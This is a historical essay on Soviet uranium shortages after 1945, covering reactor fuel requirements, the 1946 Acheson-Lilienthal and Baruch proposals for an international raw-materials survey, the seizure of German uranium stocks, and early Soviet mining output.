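# Soviet uranium shortages after 1945 and what an international raw-materials survey would have revealed

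## Why uranium mattered and what was proposed in 1946

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. For much of that time its programme was short of uranium, which every atomic bomb depends on. It gathered what it could from mines in Central Asia, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and from stores that Soviet specialists found in defeated Germany. In June 1946 the United States proposed an international body to control atomic energy. That body would have begun with a raw-materials survey to establish where uranium and thorium lay, how much there was and who was mining it. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and the survey never took place.

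American forecasters mostly predicted the first Soviet bomb several years too late. If Moscow had let inspectors count its uranium in 1946 or 1947, the count might have made that error worse. Soviet production was low in those years, and an official who took it as a forecast could have pushed the predicted date back even more. What Washington learned would have depended largely on which quantity the inspectors counted and how that quantity relates to a bomb.

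### From ore to plutonium

In March 1946, a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, explained the importance of uranium in an American planning paper, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, it releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Uranium is the only natural substance found in any quantity that can sustain such a reaction. Thorium can also yield a bomb material, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start the process. The board noted that rich uranium deposits form only under special geological conditions, which limited the area inspectors would have to cover. It also expected prospectors to find many new deposits, so any list drawn up in 1946 would soon have been out of date.

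Making a plutonium bomb requires a large amount of uranium ore. In 1947 Combine No. 6, the Soviet mining enterprise in Central Asia, processed 176,600 tons of ore to get 66 tons of uranium, or nearly 2,700 tons of ore per ton of uranium, according to Shamberg (2001) in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*. Its plants turned the ore into a concentrate that was 40% uranium, which chemists elsewhere purified into oxide and reduced to metal. Purification was the hard part, because traces of elements such as boron absorb the neutrons that a chain reaction needs. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet project, set the specification for the metal in November 1944 and had an ingot of more than a kilogram by December, but his first reactor needed about 50 tons.

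In that reactor, pieces of uranium sat in a lattice of graphite, which slows neutrons down and makes them better at splitting uranium. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (variety of the element) that splits readily, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Uranium-238 absorbs some of the neutrons and turns into short-lived neptunium, then into plutonium. *The atomic bomb* (2026) describes this as an inevitable consequence of irradiating natural uranium for long enough. Workers then take the fuel out, dissolve it in acid and separate the plutonium. Shamberg puts the yield at only 0.01% of the uranium, or 100 grams per ton, and each ton of fuel used up 11.6 tons of nitric acid. Metallurgists then made the plutonium into metal and shaped it into hemispheres for the bomb.

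A bomb can also be made without plutonium, by separating uranium-235 from natural uranium, as the Americans did for Hiroshima. Soviet engineers were building plants for this too. But Chernyshev (2025), who works at the Russian weapons centre in Sarov, dates the first product of their diffusion plant to November 1949, after the first Soviet test, so only the plutonium route is relevant to the first Soviet bomb.

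### The first load and the later supply

A reactor will not run on a small amount of uranium. *Statement Of The Problem*, a chapter of the official American account that the physicist Henry Smyth wrote in 1945, explains why. Neutrons escape through the surface of the uranium, which grows with the square of its radius, while fission happens throughout the volume, which grows with the cube. The ratio of surface to volume for a sphere of radius r is 3/r, so doubling the radius roughly halves the relative loss of neutrons but takes eight times the uranium. Below a certain critical size, too many neutrons escape and the chain reaction dies out, so a reactor with nine-tenths of its critical load makes no useful amount of plutonium.

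Kurchatov's team worked up to the critical size by building four successively larger piles in Moscow between August and November 1946 and dismantling each one, according to *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025). The fifth became the reactor F-1 ("Physics-1"), which started up on 25 December after the builders had laid its 62nd layer. Chernyshev gives its load as 34.8 tons of uranium metal and 12.9 tons of uranium dioxide, or about 46 tons of uranium. Shamberg gives 45 tons and *Piles of piles* (2020) gives 50. Enrico Fermi's first reactor in Chicago had used about 42 tons of metal and oxide in 1942, so anyone in Washington with access to the wartime files could have worked out roughly what Kurchatov needed. The Soviet production reactor, built in the Urals to make plutonium in bomb quantities, took another 150 tons, so the two reactors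 together needed nearly 200 tons before there could be a bomb.

Those figures are for reactors that use graphite to slow neutrons. A reactor that uses heavy water, in which a heavier isotope replaces ordinary hydrogen, needs 10 to 15 times less uranium by Shamberg's account. Canada's small experimental ZEEP reactor started up in September 1945 with 15 tons of oxide. Kurchatov still chose graphite because he expected it to deliver plutonium a year sooner. An inspector who found only 20 tons of uranium in Soviet hands could not have concluded from that alone that the Soviets were unable to build a reactor.

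At Shamberg's rounded rate of 100 grams of plutonium per ton of uranium, the production reactor's full load of 150 tons yields about 15 kg, and making more requires fresh uranium. Chernyshev puts the total Soviet plutonium stock at the end of 1949 at 19 kg. At the same rate, that means about 190 tons of irradiated fuel, already more than the reactor held at one time. The date of the first bomb therefore depended on how soon the Soviet Union could assemble the reactor's first full load, and the number of later bombs depended on how much uranium arrived each year.

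### Reserves, output, stocks and grade

Four measures of uranium recur in the records, and it is easy to slide from one to another:

- Reserves are the uranium estimated to be still in the ground in known deposits.
- Output is the uranium recovered from ore in a given year.
- Stocks are uranium already mined or captured and held above ground.
- Grade is the share of an ore's weight that is uranium.

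An imaginary country wants to fill a reactor that holds 150 tons of uranium. Its one deposit has reserves of 1,000 tons at a grade of 0.1%, its mines produce 50 tons a year, and it has stocks of 100 tons in a warehouse. The reserves are enough to fill the reactor six times, but their size doesn't show how soon it could be filled. That would take three years from output alone, or one year if the country also used its stocks. The labour required depends on the grade, because miners must dig at least 50,000 tons of ore a year to sustain that output at 0.1% and twice as much at 0.05%. Geologists who visited only the deposit would have measured the reserves and the grade but missed the warehouse stocks, which in this case have the most effect on when the reactor could be filled.

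The real figures for 1949 could have misled a reader in the same way. According to Chernyshev, the Soviet Union had accumulated 25% as much natural uranium as the United States by that year, but its supply in 1949 alone was 86% of the American supply. The first figure by itself would have suggested that the Soviet Union was far behind, and the second that it had almost caught up.

The sources also differ in their units. Officials of the time usually counted uranium as the oxide U3O8, although Shamberg's figures for Eastern Europe, for instance, are for the metal contained in the ore. Three uranium atoms weigh 3 × 238 = 714 units and eight oxygen atoms 8 × 16 = 128, so uranium makes up 714/842, or about 0.85, of the oxide by weight. A reactor load of 150 tons of metal therefore corresponds to about 177 tons of oxide. The same factor applies to ore grades. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor,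 2021) gives the ore of Tiuia-Muiun, an old radium mine in what is now Kyrgyzstan, as 0.14 to 4.52% oxide, which is 0.12 to 3.8% uranium.

### From the Soviet decision to the test

In September 1944, almost a year before Hiroshima, Kurchatov complained to Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, that the position on raw materials and isotope separation was "particularly unfavorable". Kovalchuk and colleagues reproduce the letter. The order to speed up the project came two weeks after Hiroshima. Chernyshev argues that an earlier order would hardly have brought the bomb forward, because the country lacked natural uranium.

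| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 1945 | The State Defence Committee, the Soviet war cabinet, creates a Special Committee under Beria to run all atomic work |
| 14 June 1946 | Bernard Baruch presents the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, the body set up that January to negotiate control |
| 19 June 1946 | Andrei Gromyko presents the Soviet counter-proposal |
| 25 December 1946 | Kurchatov starts F-1 in Moscow |
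| 19 June 1948 | The production reactor in the Urals begins operation; it reaches full power three days later |
| 29 August 1949 | The first Soviet bomb explodes near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan |

The original Soviet plan of 1945 had called for a test in 1947. Chernyshev's argument about uranium explains the early part of the delay well, but it explains less of the last fourteen months, because by then the production reactor had its uranium. Breakdowns forced its operators to shut it down from January to late March 1949, and the separation plant delivered its first final product only in February. A count of uranium could have helped to set an earliest date for the bomb, but not to predict breakdowns at the reactor or delays in chemical separation.

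Baruch's proposal of June 1946 was largely the scheme of Lilienthal's board. An Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and the plants that could lead to a bomb, and it would first have to find out where the uranium was. The board had kept silent on enforcement so as not to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union, but Baruch insisted on punishment that no veto in the Security Council could block, as the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* recounts. Gromyko wanted governments to sign a convention before any controls were set up, promising not to use, make or keep atomic weapons and to destroy existing ones within three months. The veto would stay. He also proposed a committee to exchange information, including the "sources and locations of raw materials", as the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled home that evening. So the Soviet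 side did offer to discuss where uranium lay, though the cable mentions no exchange of tonnages, and Gromyko left the policing of production to a second committee. Neither government changed its position. The Soviet delegate abstained when the commission voted on Baruch's proposal at the end of December, less than a week after F-1 had secretly begun running, and by early 1947 the plan was dead in practice.

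### The surviving records

Nobody outside the Soviet government could check its uranium figures until the 1990s. The main published source is *Atomnyi proekt SSSR* (1998), a series of documents that Lev Ryabev edited with the Russian atomic ministry. By 2010 the series had grown to three volumes in twelve books, and the first book of the second volume covers 1945 to 1949. *The development of the first Soviet atomic bomb* (Goncharov and Ryabev, 2001) also draws on documents from 1939 to 1949. Ryabev was an official of the ministry, and Goncharov worked at the weapons centre. The people who chose the documents therefore had a stake in the story, though that is no reason to reject the tonnages.

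Russia is still releasing papers on the Soviet atomic project. In October 2019 Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, released another batch, including Beria's order of 15 May 1945 to ship German equipment to a Soviet laboratory, according to The Moscow Times (2019). In 2025 Russian foreign intelligence gave Rosatom more files, including a 14-page memorandum by Kurchatov on enrichment, according to TASS's *Russian intelligence declassifies batch of documents related to Soviet atomic project* (2025).

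Central European mining records are the best outside check on the Russian series. Ore shipped to the Soviet Union from Czechoslovak or East German mines should appear in both the mines' records and the Soviet ones. Historians gained access to the files of the Czechoslovak mines and of Wismut, the Soviet-owned company that mined uranium in East Germany from 1947, after the communist governments fell in 1989. *The End of the Soviet Uranium Gap*, by Karlsch and Zeman, is the standard study of the Soviet uranium agreements with the two countries. They expanded it into the book *Uranium Matters* (2008).

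American diplomatic records opened much earlier. The Acheson-Lilienthal report was public within weeks of its completion. The State Department reprinted the speeches of Baruch and Gromyko in 1960 and published its internal papers on the 1946 negotiations in 1972. The intelligence estimates of the Soviet bomb came out later and piecemeal. Translated telegrams from the Soviet side of the negotiations are now online, including *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov* (1946), in which Gromyko forwarded Baruch's text of 5 December to Moscow.

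## What the planning papers say the survey would have covered

Three sets of papers describe the raw-materials survey: the report that Lilienthal's board finished in March 1946, Baruch's speech of that June, and the reports that the UN Atomic Energy Commission wrote in December 1946 and September 1947. The board and Baruch put uranium at or near the start of the new authority's work. The papers are less clear on whether surveyors would only look for ore in the ground or would also count output and stocks, which bear more directly on when a bomb could be built.

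### The board's survey

Lilienthal's board described the survey most fully in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The board wanted the Atomic Development Authority to own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium. The Authority would run the mines and refineries, own the stockpiles and sell by-products such as radium. It would also survey the world continuously and look for ways to recover uranium from rock that held very little of it.

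The survey would also have helped catch cheats. The board had rejected any treaty under which governments kept their own atomic plants while inspectors watched for misuse. By one estimate, a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters. If only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, an inspector would just have to find any other mine, without working out what its ore was for. The board called the opening of such a mine a "red light". It planned no other systematic or large-scale inspection, and expected quick control of raw materials to make the more burdensome kinds unnecessary.

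Geologists and mining engineers would have to enter the countries they surveyed. The board hoped to restrict their access from the start and to narrow it further as they ruled areas out, but the Authority would keep the right to return to any region if new knowledge justified it. If the Authority suspected a plant or laboratory that it had no right to enter under the survey, it would take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could then ask the government to let inspectors in. The board admitted that this idea raised "a host of questions".

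Neither procedure was well suited to finding a warehouse full of captured uranium oxide. A geologist would have had no reason to visit one, and the Authority would have had no case to bring to the court without some earlier evidence. The Authority was supposed to own all stockpiles, so a government that signed would presumably have had to declare its stores. Finding an undeclared store would have depended largely on a tip-off.

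### What each side would hand over, and when

The last part of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* describes the transition to international control. The UN commission would discuss the plan, governments would ratify a charter, and the charter would create the Authority. The Authority's first major activity would be "obtaining cognizance and control over the raw materials situation". Cognizance, or knowledge, could come before full control, because the charter might at first limit the Authority's freedom to change how uranium was distributed among nations. The Soviet Union could then have kept its uranium for a time, but foreigners would have known about it.

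The board saw a major technical problem in making the geological survey reliable without making it prohibitively difficult, and added that access would be a political problem too. It suggested more tentatively that the Authority might need a system for "interim recording and accounting" of raw-material operations and of the American production plants. This suggestion is more useful than the passages on geology for estimating when the Soviet Union would have a bomb, because accounts of mining operations would have included output figures.

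The board fixed very little of the schedule beyond raw materials. The charter might require the Authority to certify that it had raw materials under satisfactory control before it took on other work. Negotiators would decide when the United States gave up its plants, its stocks of bomb material, its bombs and its weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. They would also decide when it gave up its own raw-material supplies, which is odd in a plan that made raw materials the first job. Most likely, the plan meant for every country to report its uranium early and hand it over later.

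Combining the board's text with the covering letter from Dean Acheson's committee, the group of officials to whom the board reported, gives roughly this exchange:

| Step | The United States would give | The Soviet Union would give |
|---|---|---|
| Talks in the UN commission | Theoretical information, largely on peaceful uses | No figures on its uranium |
| Ratified charter | Most of its remaining scientific knowledge | Agreement that an international body should own uranium |
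| Raw materials | All it knew about finding and extracting uranium; access for surveyors | The same |
| Production plants | Industrial know-how and, at a date still to be negotiated, the plants themselves | Any reactors or enrichment plants it had built |
| Explosives | The design of the bomb, the bombs and Los Alamos | Any weapons work of its own |

The obligations at the raw-materials step look equal, and they were not trivial for the Americans. Since 1944 the Combined Development Trust, a secret Anglo-American body, had been buying up uranium and thorium. According to minutes later published by the Department of State, General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, said the Trust was trying to get exclusive control of all deposits and supplies worldwide. An honest American declaration would have exposed those purchases, and international ownership of the deposits would have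 ended them.

Still, the United States would have kept its bombs and factories during this step. To reassure American readers, the board pointed out that the facilities would still be on American soil if the plan broke down halfway. Other governments noticed this too. In a *Cablegram from Australian Delegation United Nations to Department of External Affairs*, the Australians described the bargain as control of everyone's raw materials in return for an American promise to reveal its know-how, factories and weapons at "some indeterminate time", if Congress agreed.

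Acheson's committee also estimated how much time the earliest American disclosures might save a country trying to arm itself. Its letter, which Barnard and colleagues printed with their report, considered a country with the industry, scientists and raw materials to do so within five years, and said the information might save it as much as a year. The committee seriously doubted that any country other than Britain or Canada could move that fast. Its estimate assumed that the country had the raw materials, which the Soviet Union was short of in March 1946. The survey could have tested that assumption, but only after the United States had released the information.

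The raw-materials step could have eased the Soviet shortage as well as revealed it, so Americans might have had to help the Soviet Union get more uranium in order to learn how little it had. Once the Authority took up raw materials, every member would have had to share all its knowledge of the subject, and the Authority would have researched how to treat poor ores. Combine No. 6 had to process huge amounts of ore for each ton of uranium, so its engineers would clearly have had a use for better methods.

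### How Baruch and the UN commission changed the survey

Baruch put more weight on information and was less definite about who would own the mines. In the speech published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said that one of the Authority's earliest purposes should be to obtain "complete and accurate information on world supplies of uranium and thorium". He didn't say whether "supplies" meant ore in the ground, ore coming out of a mine or oxide in a warehouse. The Authority would bring these supplies under its "dominion", in a form that depended on the geology and economics of each deposit. He argued that nobody could draw up fair production plans until everyone had all the current information about the world's sources, so governments would have had to reveal their uranium before they knew exactly what would happen to it.

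He also said that the plan would take effect in stages, which the charter should fix, but he gave no dates. The United States would stop making bombs once an adequate system of control was working. Until the treaty had been ratified, the United States would disclose only what delegates needed to understand the American proposals.

A later American memorandum departed further from the board's scheme. Wu (1972) reports in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, that the Authority would own all the uranium and thorium that mines produced, but would supervise national mining and concentrating operations instead of taking them over. To count output, it would therefore have to rely on the mines' books and whatever its inspectors could check, rather than on its own knowledge of how much ore it had dug.

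The UN Atomic Energy Commission took a similar position in December 1946. Its scientific committee had confirmed the special role of uranium and thorium, and the *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946) adopted that finding. According to Wu, the commission decided that the international agency need not own mines or ore still in the ground. Control would begin when the ore was "severed from the ground" and continue until the uranium became nuclear fuel. The agency could use accounting, inspection, supervision, management and licensing, alone or in combination. Miners would therefore have had to account for uranium as soon as they dug it up, but the agency would have had a weaker claim on the deposit itself than under the board's plan.

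The commission's Committee Two, which worked out the controls, included "aerial or ground survey" among the ways to guard against clandestine activities. Neither Baruch nor the board had mentioned aircraft in describing the survey. From the air, inspectors could have looked for roads, waste heaps and miners' housing in places where a government had declared no mine. The committee expected this part of the work to bring the agency into conflict with national sovereignty, and it put off the details until the agency's powers were defined.

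The second report, dated 11 September 1947, tried to supply those details. It contained 21 proposals on inspections, surveys and exploration, six of them about clandestine work. Inspectors could visit "any accessible place", though in some circumstances they would need a warrant or special consent. The report discussed whether a national or an international court should issue the warrants. The commission noted that the agency's budget would also limit its searches.

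| | The board, March 1946 | Baruch, June 1946 | UN commission, December 1946 | UN commission, September 1947 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | Continuous surveys; Authority owns or leases useful deposits | Continuous surveys; "dominion" in varying forms | Agency need not own mines or ore in the ground | Agency holds source materials in trust for all members |
| Output | Authority runs the mines; possibly interim accounts before that | Covered only if "supplies" includes it | Control from the moment ore leaves the ground | Detailed proposals on mining and refining |
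| Stocks | Authority owns them | No single centre for stockpiles; no procedure for counting existing ones | Control until the uranium becomes nuclear fuel | Treaty sets principles for where stockpiles of bomb material may lie |
| Access | Surveyors may return to any region; court procedure for other suspected sites | "Adequate ingress and egress" | Unimpeded, in every participating nation | Any accessible place, sometimes with a warrant or consent |
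| Air survey | No mention | No mention | One means of finding hidden work | Procedures for air and ground surveys |
| Left open | Compensation, choice of mines, dates of later steps | Form of control for each deposit, dates of stages | Powers to search for hidden work | Compensation and sites of plants, for agreement with each nation |

The rules for the survey became more usable as the survey itself became less likely. By the time the commission had set out who could inspect what, F-1 had been running for more than eight months and the Soviet production reactor was nine months from starting. Moscow still opposed both international ownership and free access for inspectors. Even a government that wanted the survey would have struggled to get teams to the mines before 1948, unless it went ahead without waiting for a treaty.

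### The American argument over the first step

The consultants on Lilienthal's board had wanted the survey first for the practical reason that an authority meant to own the world's uranium would have to find it. Wu recounts that their original draft contained no schedule for the transition, except that a raw-materials survey would have to come at the start.

Acheson's committee wanted the stages spelled out to protect the United States. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American science during the war, pointed out that the country had sent most of its soldiers home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. If America gave up its monopoly in a single step, the Soviet Union would be the stronger side. Groves wanted the stages to be as explicit as possible so that the public would know where it would stand "if someone suddenly doublecrossed them".

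Acheson saw the early stages as a test of whether other countries would cooperate. If they cooperated in the first stage, the Authority could go on to the next, and if they showed bad faith it would stop. Since raw materials came first, the survey would have become the test. On this view, the survey could be useful even if it produced poor figures, because a government that kept geologists out or concealed a mine would have revealed its bad faith while the United States still held the bombs.

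The consultants disliked writing this down. They were realistic about the Soviet Union, but they thought a timetable based on distrust was bad tactics and would have preferred to work out the stages through negotiation. They wrote the section on transition anyway, partly because someone else would have written it if they had refused.

*Memorandum of Conversation* records a more direct interest in Soviet secrets. It is Hancock's note of a talk on 5 April 1946 at Baruch's home between members of Baruch's team and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had run Los Alamos during the war. Hancock noted that Oppenheimer thought it important to find out "what Russia has, what she plans to do". Oppenheimer also judged the proposed system entirely incompatible with the Soviet one, but advised making an honourable proposal and seeing whether Moscow had the will to cooperate. Hancock put the remark about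 Russian holdings under intelligence and did not link it to the survey, but the survey would have supplied part of the answer. Geologists measuring Soviet uranium under a treaty would have collected the same kind of figures as spies, so a suspicious government had good reason to doubt that the survey was a neutral scientific exercise.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff advised that an exchange of information on raw materials "should not be undertaken at the present", though they accepted a restricted exchange of basic science and scientists. Their paper, which the State Department later published, was meant to inform the department's instructions to the American delegation at the United Nations. An exchange on raw materials would have required the Americans to reveal information too, including the Trust's purchases.

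The published plans put the survey after ratification, which would have made it more reliable but much later. A survey held before the treaty, or without one, could have started in 1946 or early 1947, when knowledge of the Soviet shortage would have been most useful to a forecaster. But it would have lost much of what the board liked about it. Soviet mines would still have been legal, so finding one would not have been a warning sign. There would have been no Authority with the right to return and look again, and the surveyors would have gone only where their hosts invited them. They would also have been asking Moscow for its most sensitive figures while Baruch was holding back further American information until ratification.

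### What a government could still hide

Specialists saw a weakness in the survey from the beginning. According to a July 1946 newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, geologists and metallurgists believed in control by inspection but expected trouble with new discoveries, which any nation could easily keep secret, whatever it had promised. Old mines appear in geological journals and trade records, but a deposit recently found by a government's own prospectors may appear only in a file in the capital, and the surveyors may already have finished surveying that district.

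The board's main reply, as Barnard and colleagues put it, was that a secret programme on a threatening scale would need so many large and peculiar undertakings, from mine to bomb, that it "should be impossible to hide". They may have been right, but inspectors might detect such a programme and still have a badly wrong figure for the country's uranium, and a forecaster needs an accurate one. Even an honest estimate of reserves would have been a minimum, because the board itself expected new finds.

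Output is harder to conceal than a new discovery, because uranium ore is mostly waste. At Combine No. 6's 1947 ratio of ore to uranium, operators hiding 50 tons of uranium a year would have had to hide the digging and processing of about 134,000 tons of ore. An inspector who knew the grade of the ore and the size of the waste heaps could have at least roughly checked the declared output.

Uranium stocks are the easiest thing to leave out of a declaration because they take up so little space. The metal is about 19 times as dense as water, so 50 tons of it takes up less than three cubic metres. Oxide powder is bulkier, but a few rooms would hold a great deal of it.

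### Three versions of the survey

The papers leave room for at least three surveys, which would have produced very different information.

The narrowest version of the survey would have covered only deposits. Geologists would have entered the Soviet Union, mapped the places where uranium occurs and estimated the reserves and their grade. This version takes the phrase "geological survey" literally and would have been the least intrusive. The surveyors would have seen working mines and could have guessed at their output, but nobody would have had to give them production figures or show them a storeroom.

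If the survey had covered declared output and stocks as well as deposits, it would have added the Soviet government's own figures. The board's interim accounts, Baruch's phrase "complete and accurate information" and the UN commission's accounting for ore all point towards this version, though the papers never describe how a country would declare uranium it already held. The value of the figures would have depended on whether the Soviet government reported its stocks honestly and whether inspectors could check declared output against the mines.

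The widest version would have included the same declarations plus access to mines in occupied or allied countries. The UN commission wanted free access in "every participating nation", and Czechoslovakia, as a UN member, could have signed for itself. Occupied Germany had no government of its own until 1949, so inspectors there would have needed permission from the occupying power, which in the Saxon mining districts was the Soviet Union. The drafters did not settle whether ore from a Soviet-run mine in Germany should count as German output, Soviet output or both.

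A survey of deposits alone would not show when the imaginary country from the previous section could fill its reactor. The country is 50 tons short of a full load and produces 50 tons a year at home, so honest declarations of its stocks and home output would indicate a wait of one year. If it also received 100 tons a year from mines in a neighbouring country it occupied, inspectors who could visit those mines too would find that its total supply was 150 tons a year and the wait only four months. An honest declaration of stocks would include foreign ore that had already arrived, but it would not show how much more was coming.

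## What Soviet records show about ore and stocks at home

By the summer of 1945, most of the Soviet Union's uranium had come from German warehouses. Soviet mines had supplied only a few tons, from ore so poor that a ton usually held less than a kilogram of uranium.

### From radium mine to uranium combine

Taboshar, in what is now northern Tajikistan, remained the richest known Soviet uranium deposit for decades. As Mellor recounts, geologists noticed a highly radioactive sample in a museum collection in 1925 and traced it to the deposit two years later. They wanted radium, which forms in tiny amounts as uranium decays, but it was so expensive to extract that the mine closed in 1929. Ichikawa (2021), in *The Uranium Resource Development in the Soviet Union in Its Early Days*, traces what happened next from Russian documents and memoirs. A state institute for rare metals went back to Taboshar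 and had a small mine there by 1935. Miners shovelled the ore into small wagons, and donkeys and camels carried it away. At the end of 1940 the government's uranium commission had just 1.5 tons of uranium.

In November 1942 the State Defence Committee ordered Taboshar to start producing uranium salts. In August 1943 it demanded a plan for at least 100 tons of uranium in 1944. But in a note that December, Kurchatov told Mikhail Pervukhin, a deputy head of the government who supervised the project, to expect only 10 tons of uranium salts in 1944. He said this was far too little for a graphite reactor and that he would have to postpone starting one indefinitely. The note appears in *Уран для мира* (2014), a history of Wismut by НП «Висмутяне», an association of the company's Russian veterans.

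Soviet officials also tried to buy uranium from the United States under Lend-Lease, the American programme of wartime aid. *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000) reports that they obtained 10 kg of metal and 300 kg of oxide and nitrate in the spring of 1943. However, *Soviet Atomic Project* (Sushchina, 2026), a short student paper, reports that nobody has found confirmation in Russian archives that Washington filled the orders. Even if it did, the purchases came to less than 1% of the uranium that F-1 later needed.

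In January 1943 a Soviet purchasing agent ordered more than 450 pounds (about 200 kg) of uranium compounds. American officials at first refused because uranium was on the list of critical war materials. General Groves stepped in to get the order approved because he thought a refusal would let the Russians infer how far the American atomic programme had got. He also hoped to follow the shipment to the Soviet atomic laboratory. He was thus trying to use uranium supplies to learn about Soviet atomic work three years before Baruch's speech.

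The Wilson Center, an American research institute, has published the same extract from Kurchatov's letter to Beria of September 1944 under two dates, as *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program* (1944) and as *Letter from Igor V. Kurchatov to Lavrenti Beria* (1946). The text supports the earlier date. Kurchatov called the situation "completely unsatisfactory" despite "major improvement in work on uranium in 1943-44", and if he had been writing in September 1946, he is unlikely to have left out the previous two years. The date matters because a letter from 1946 would suggest that the programme was still as badly off after the German uranium arrived.

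On 3 December 1944, a little over two months after the letter, the State Defence Committee made Beria supervisor of the uranium work. On 8 December it gave prospecting, mining and processing to his secret police, the NKVD, which also ran the Soviet labour camps. The NKVD forced camp prisoners to work in mines and mills that had previously employed ordinary workers. During 1945 the workforce at the uranium mines and construction sites rose from 300 to 10,000.

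Combine No. 6 was the NKVD's main uranium enterprise, with seven mines and five plants for concentrating ore. Camp prisoners helped build it. It was almost certainly founded by a State Defence Committee decree of 15 May 1945. Ichikawa gives the year as 1946, but the committee ceased to exist in September 1945, and Ichikawa himself records the combine's transfer from the NKVD to the new atomic administration that October.

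The reorganisation came too late to produce much uranium before the war ended. In May 1945 Kurchatov's laboratory had access to seven tons of uranium oxide, as Oleynikov notes. It contained about six tons of uranium, an eighth of what F-1 would need.

### The search for German oxide

Soviet troops took Berlin on 2 May 1945, and a group of atomic specialists led by Avraami Zavenyagin, one of Beria's deputies, arrived the next day. They had come to find out how far German atomic research had got and to collect equipment, documents and scientists. Two physicists in the group, Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, decided to look for uranium too. They reasoned that the Germans had probably seized some stocks from occupied Belgium, whose colony in the Congo had rich uranium mines.

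Zavenyagin lent the Soviet physicists a car and driver. He already had reason for optimism, because an NKVD officer had reported in April that a store at Stassfurt had held about 1,200 tons of sodium uranate, a uranium compound, from Belgium. The Germans had sent 150 to 200 tons of it back in 1944. But by the time the physicists reached Germany, nearly all the rest was gone. According to НП «Висмутяне», an American team emptied most of the store in five or six days from 15 April, although Stassfurt was in the future Soviet zone.

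The Americans had also tried to keep the Auer company's uranium works at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, out of Soviet hands. On 15 March, at Groves's suggestion, 612 bombers had dropped nearly 1,700 tons of bombs on it and destroyed all the buildings above ground. A Soviet team still found nearly 100 tons of fairly pure uranium oxide there, along with technical specifications and contracts.

Khariton and Kikoin set off before they heard about this find. Oleynikov tells the story from an account that became public in 1996. At a former paint factory in the Berlin district of Grünau, a bookkeeper pointed them to a small building where someone had been experimenting with uranium. The factory's records showed that a company called Rohes had shipped several hundred tons of uranium, but not where it had ended up. In Potsdam they learned the name of the man who ran the company's Belgian office. Soviet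 military counterintelligence arrested him, and after a night of interrogation he said the uranium was in a town called Neustadt.

Germany had about 20 towns named Neustadt, ten of them in the Soviet zone. The physicists visited nine without success. The tenth, Neustadt am Glewe, had a leather tannery whose warehouse seemed to contain only barrels of lead for treating hides. The chief engineer mentioned that another firm had left some goods next to the lead. These were barrels of uranium oxide. When Kikoin telephoned for a column of trucks, Zavenyagin at first thought it was a joke. The loading took a day, with townspeople pressed into helping, and more than 100 tons went to Moscow.

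Uranium was easy to miss, even for people who controlled the country and could arrest witnesses. In August 1949, more than four years after Soviet specialists began searching the zone, German workers clearing a disused salt mine found another 15 barrels of yellow powder 345 metres underground. The powder weighed about 3.5 tons and was up to 65% uranium.

Kurchatov wrote in 1946 that Zavenyagin's group had brought home 300 tons of captured "uranium oxide and other uranium compounds". A January 1946 report to Stalin, which Kurchatov helped write, put the amount taken from Germany and Czechoslovakia in 1945 at 220 tons. The figures are compatible because the first is the gross weight of the compounds and the second is the weight of the uranium in them.

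The 300-ton haul was mixed, so it contained less than the 254 tons or so of uranium in 300 tons of pure U3O8. Pure sodium uranate is about 75% uranium, and less pure powders contain less. The 220 tons presumably also included a Czechoslovak consignment of October 1945, which contained 24.7 tons of uranium. If so, about 195 tons came from Germany, or 65% of the 300 tons, which is a reasonable average for a mixture of oxide and poorer material.

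The published weights of the finds at Oranienburg and Neustadt add up to little more than 200 of the 300 tons. Oleynikov considers the 300-ton total consistent with estimates for the two sites, but either the published weights are too low or roughly a third of the material came from somewhere else.

### Poor ore and rapid growth

Meanwhile, geologists sent out 90 prospecting parties within the Soviet Union itself in 1945 and found uranium in limestone in Tajikistan and Kyrgyzstan. In 1946 and 1947 they found it at two iron-ore mines in Ukraine, Pervomaisk and Zheltorechenskoye, and in the Beshtau and Byk mountains of the North Caucasus.

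In March 1946 the government offered a prize to speed up the search for uranium. To qualify, a deposit had to contain at least 1,000 tons of uranium in ore averaging at least 1%. The leader of the successful party would receive a furnished house anywhere in the country, a car, free travel for life and free education for their children. Soviet ore was much poorer than the prize required. According to Ichikawa, ore from the two Ukrainian mines averaged 0.05% uranium in 1946, and ore from Central Asia averaged 0.07%. The country's known reserves were about 1,400 tons in January 1947, probably counted as metal, so a single prize-winning deposit would have increased them by at least 70%.

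The grade makes it possible to check the combine's output. In 1946 Combine No. 6 mined 18,000 tons of ore. At 0.07%, this contained:

18,000 × 0.0007 = 12.6 tons of uranium

Soviet plants recovered about 56% of the uranium in their ore on average and lost the rest in processing. The expected output was therefore:

12.6 × 0.56 = 7.1 tons of uranium

Ichikawa gives the actual output as 7 tons. This is a good match, but the figures are not completely independent, since the output and the recovery rate both come from the same Russian history. The grade comes from the published Soviet documents. In 1947, by Shamberg's account, the combine got 66 tons of uranium from 176,600 tons of ore. If the grade was still 0.07%, the plants recovered 53% of the uranium.

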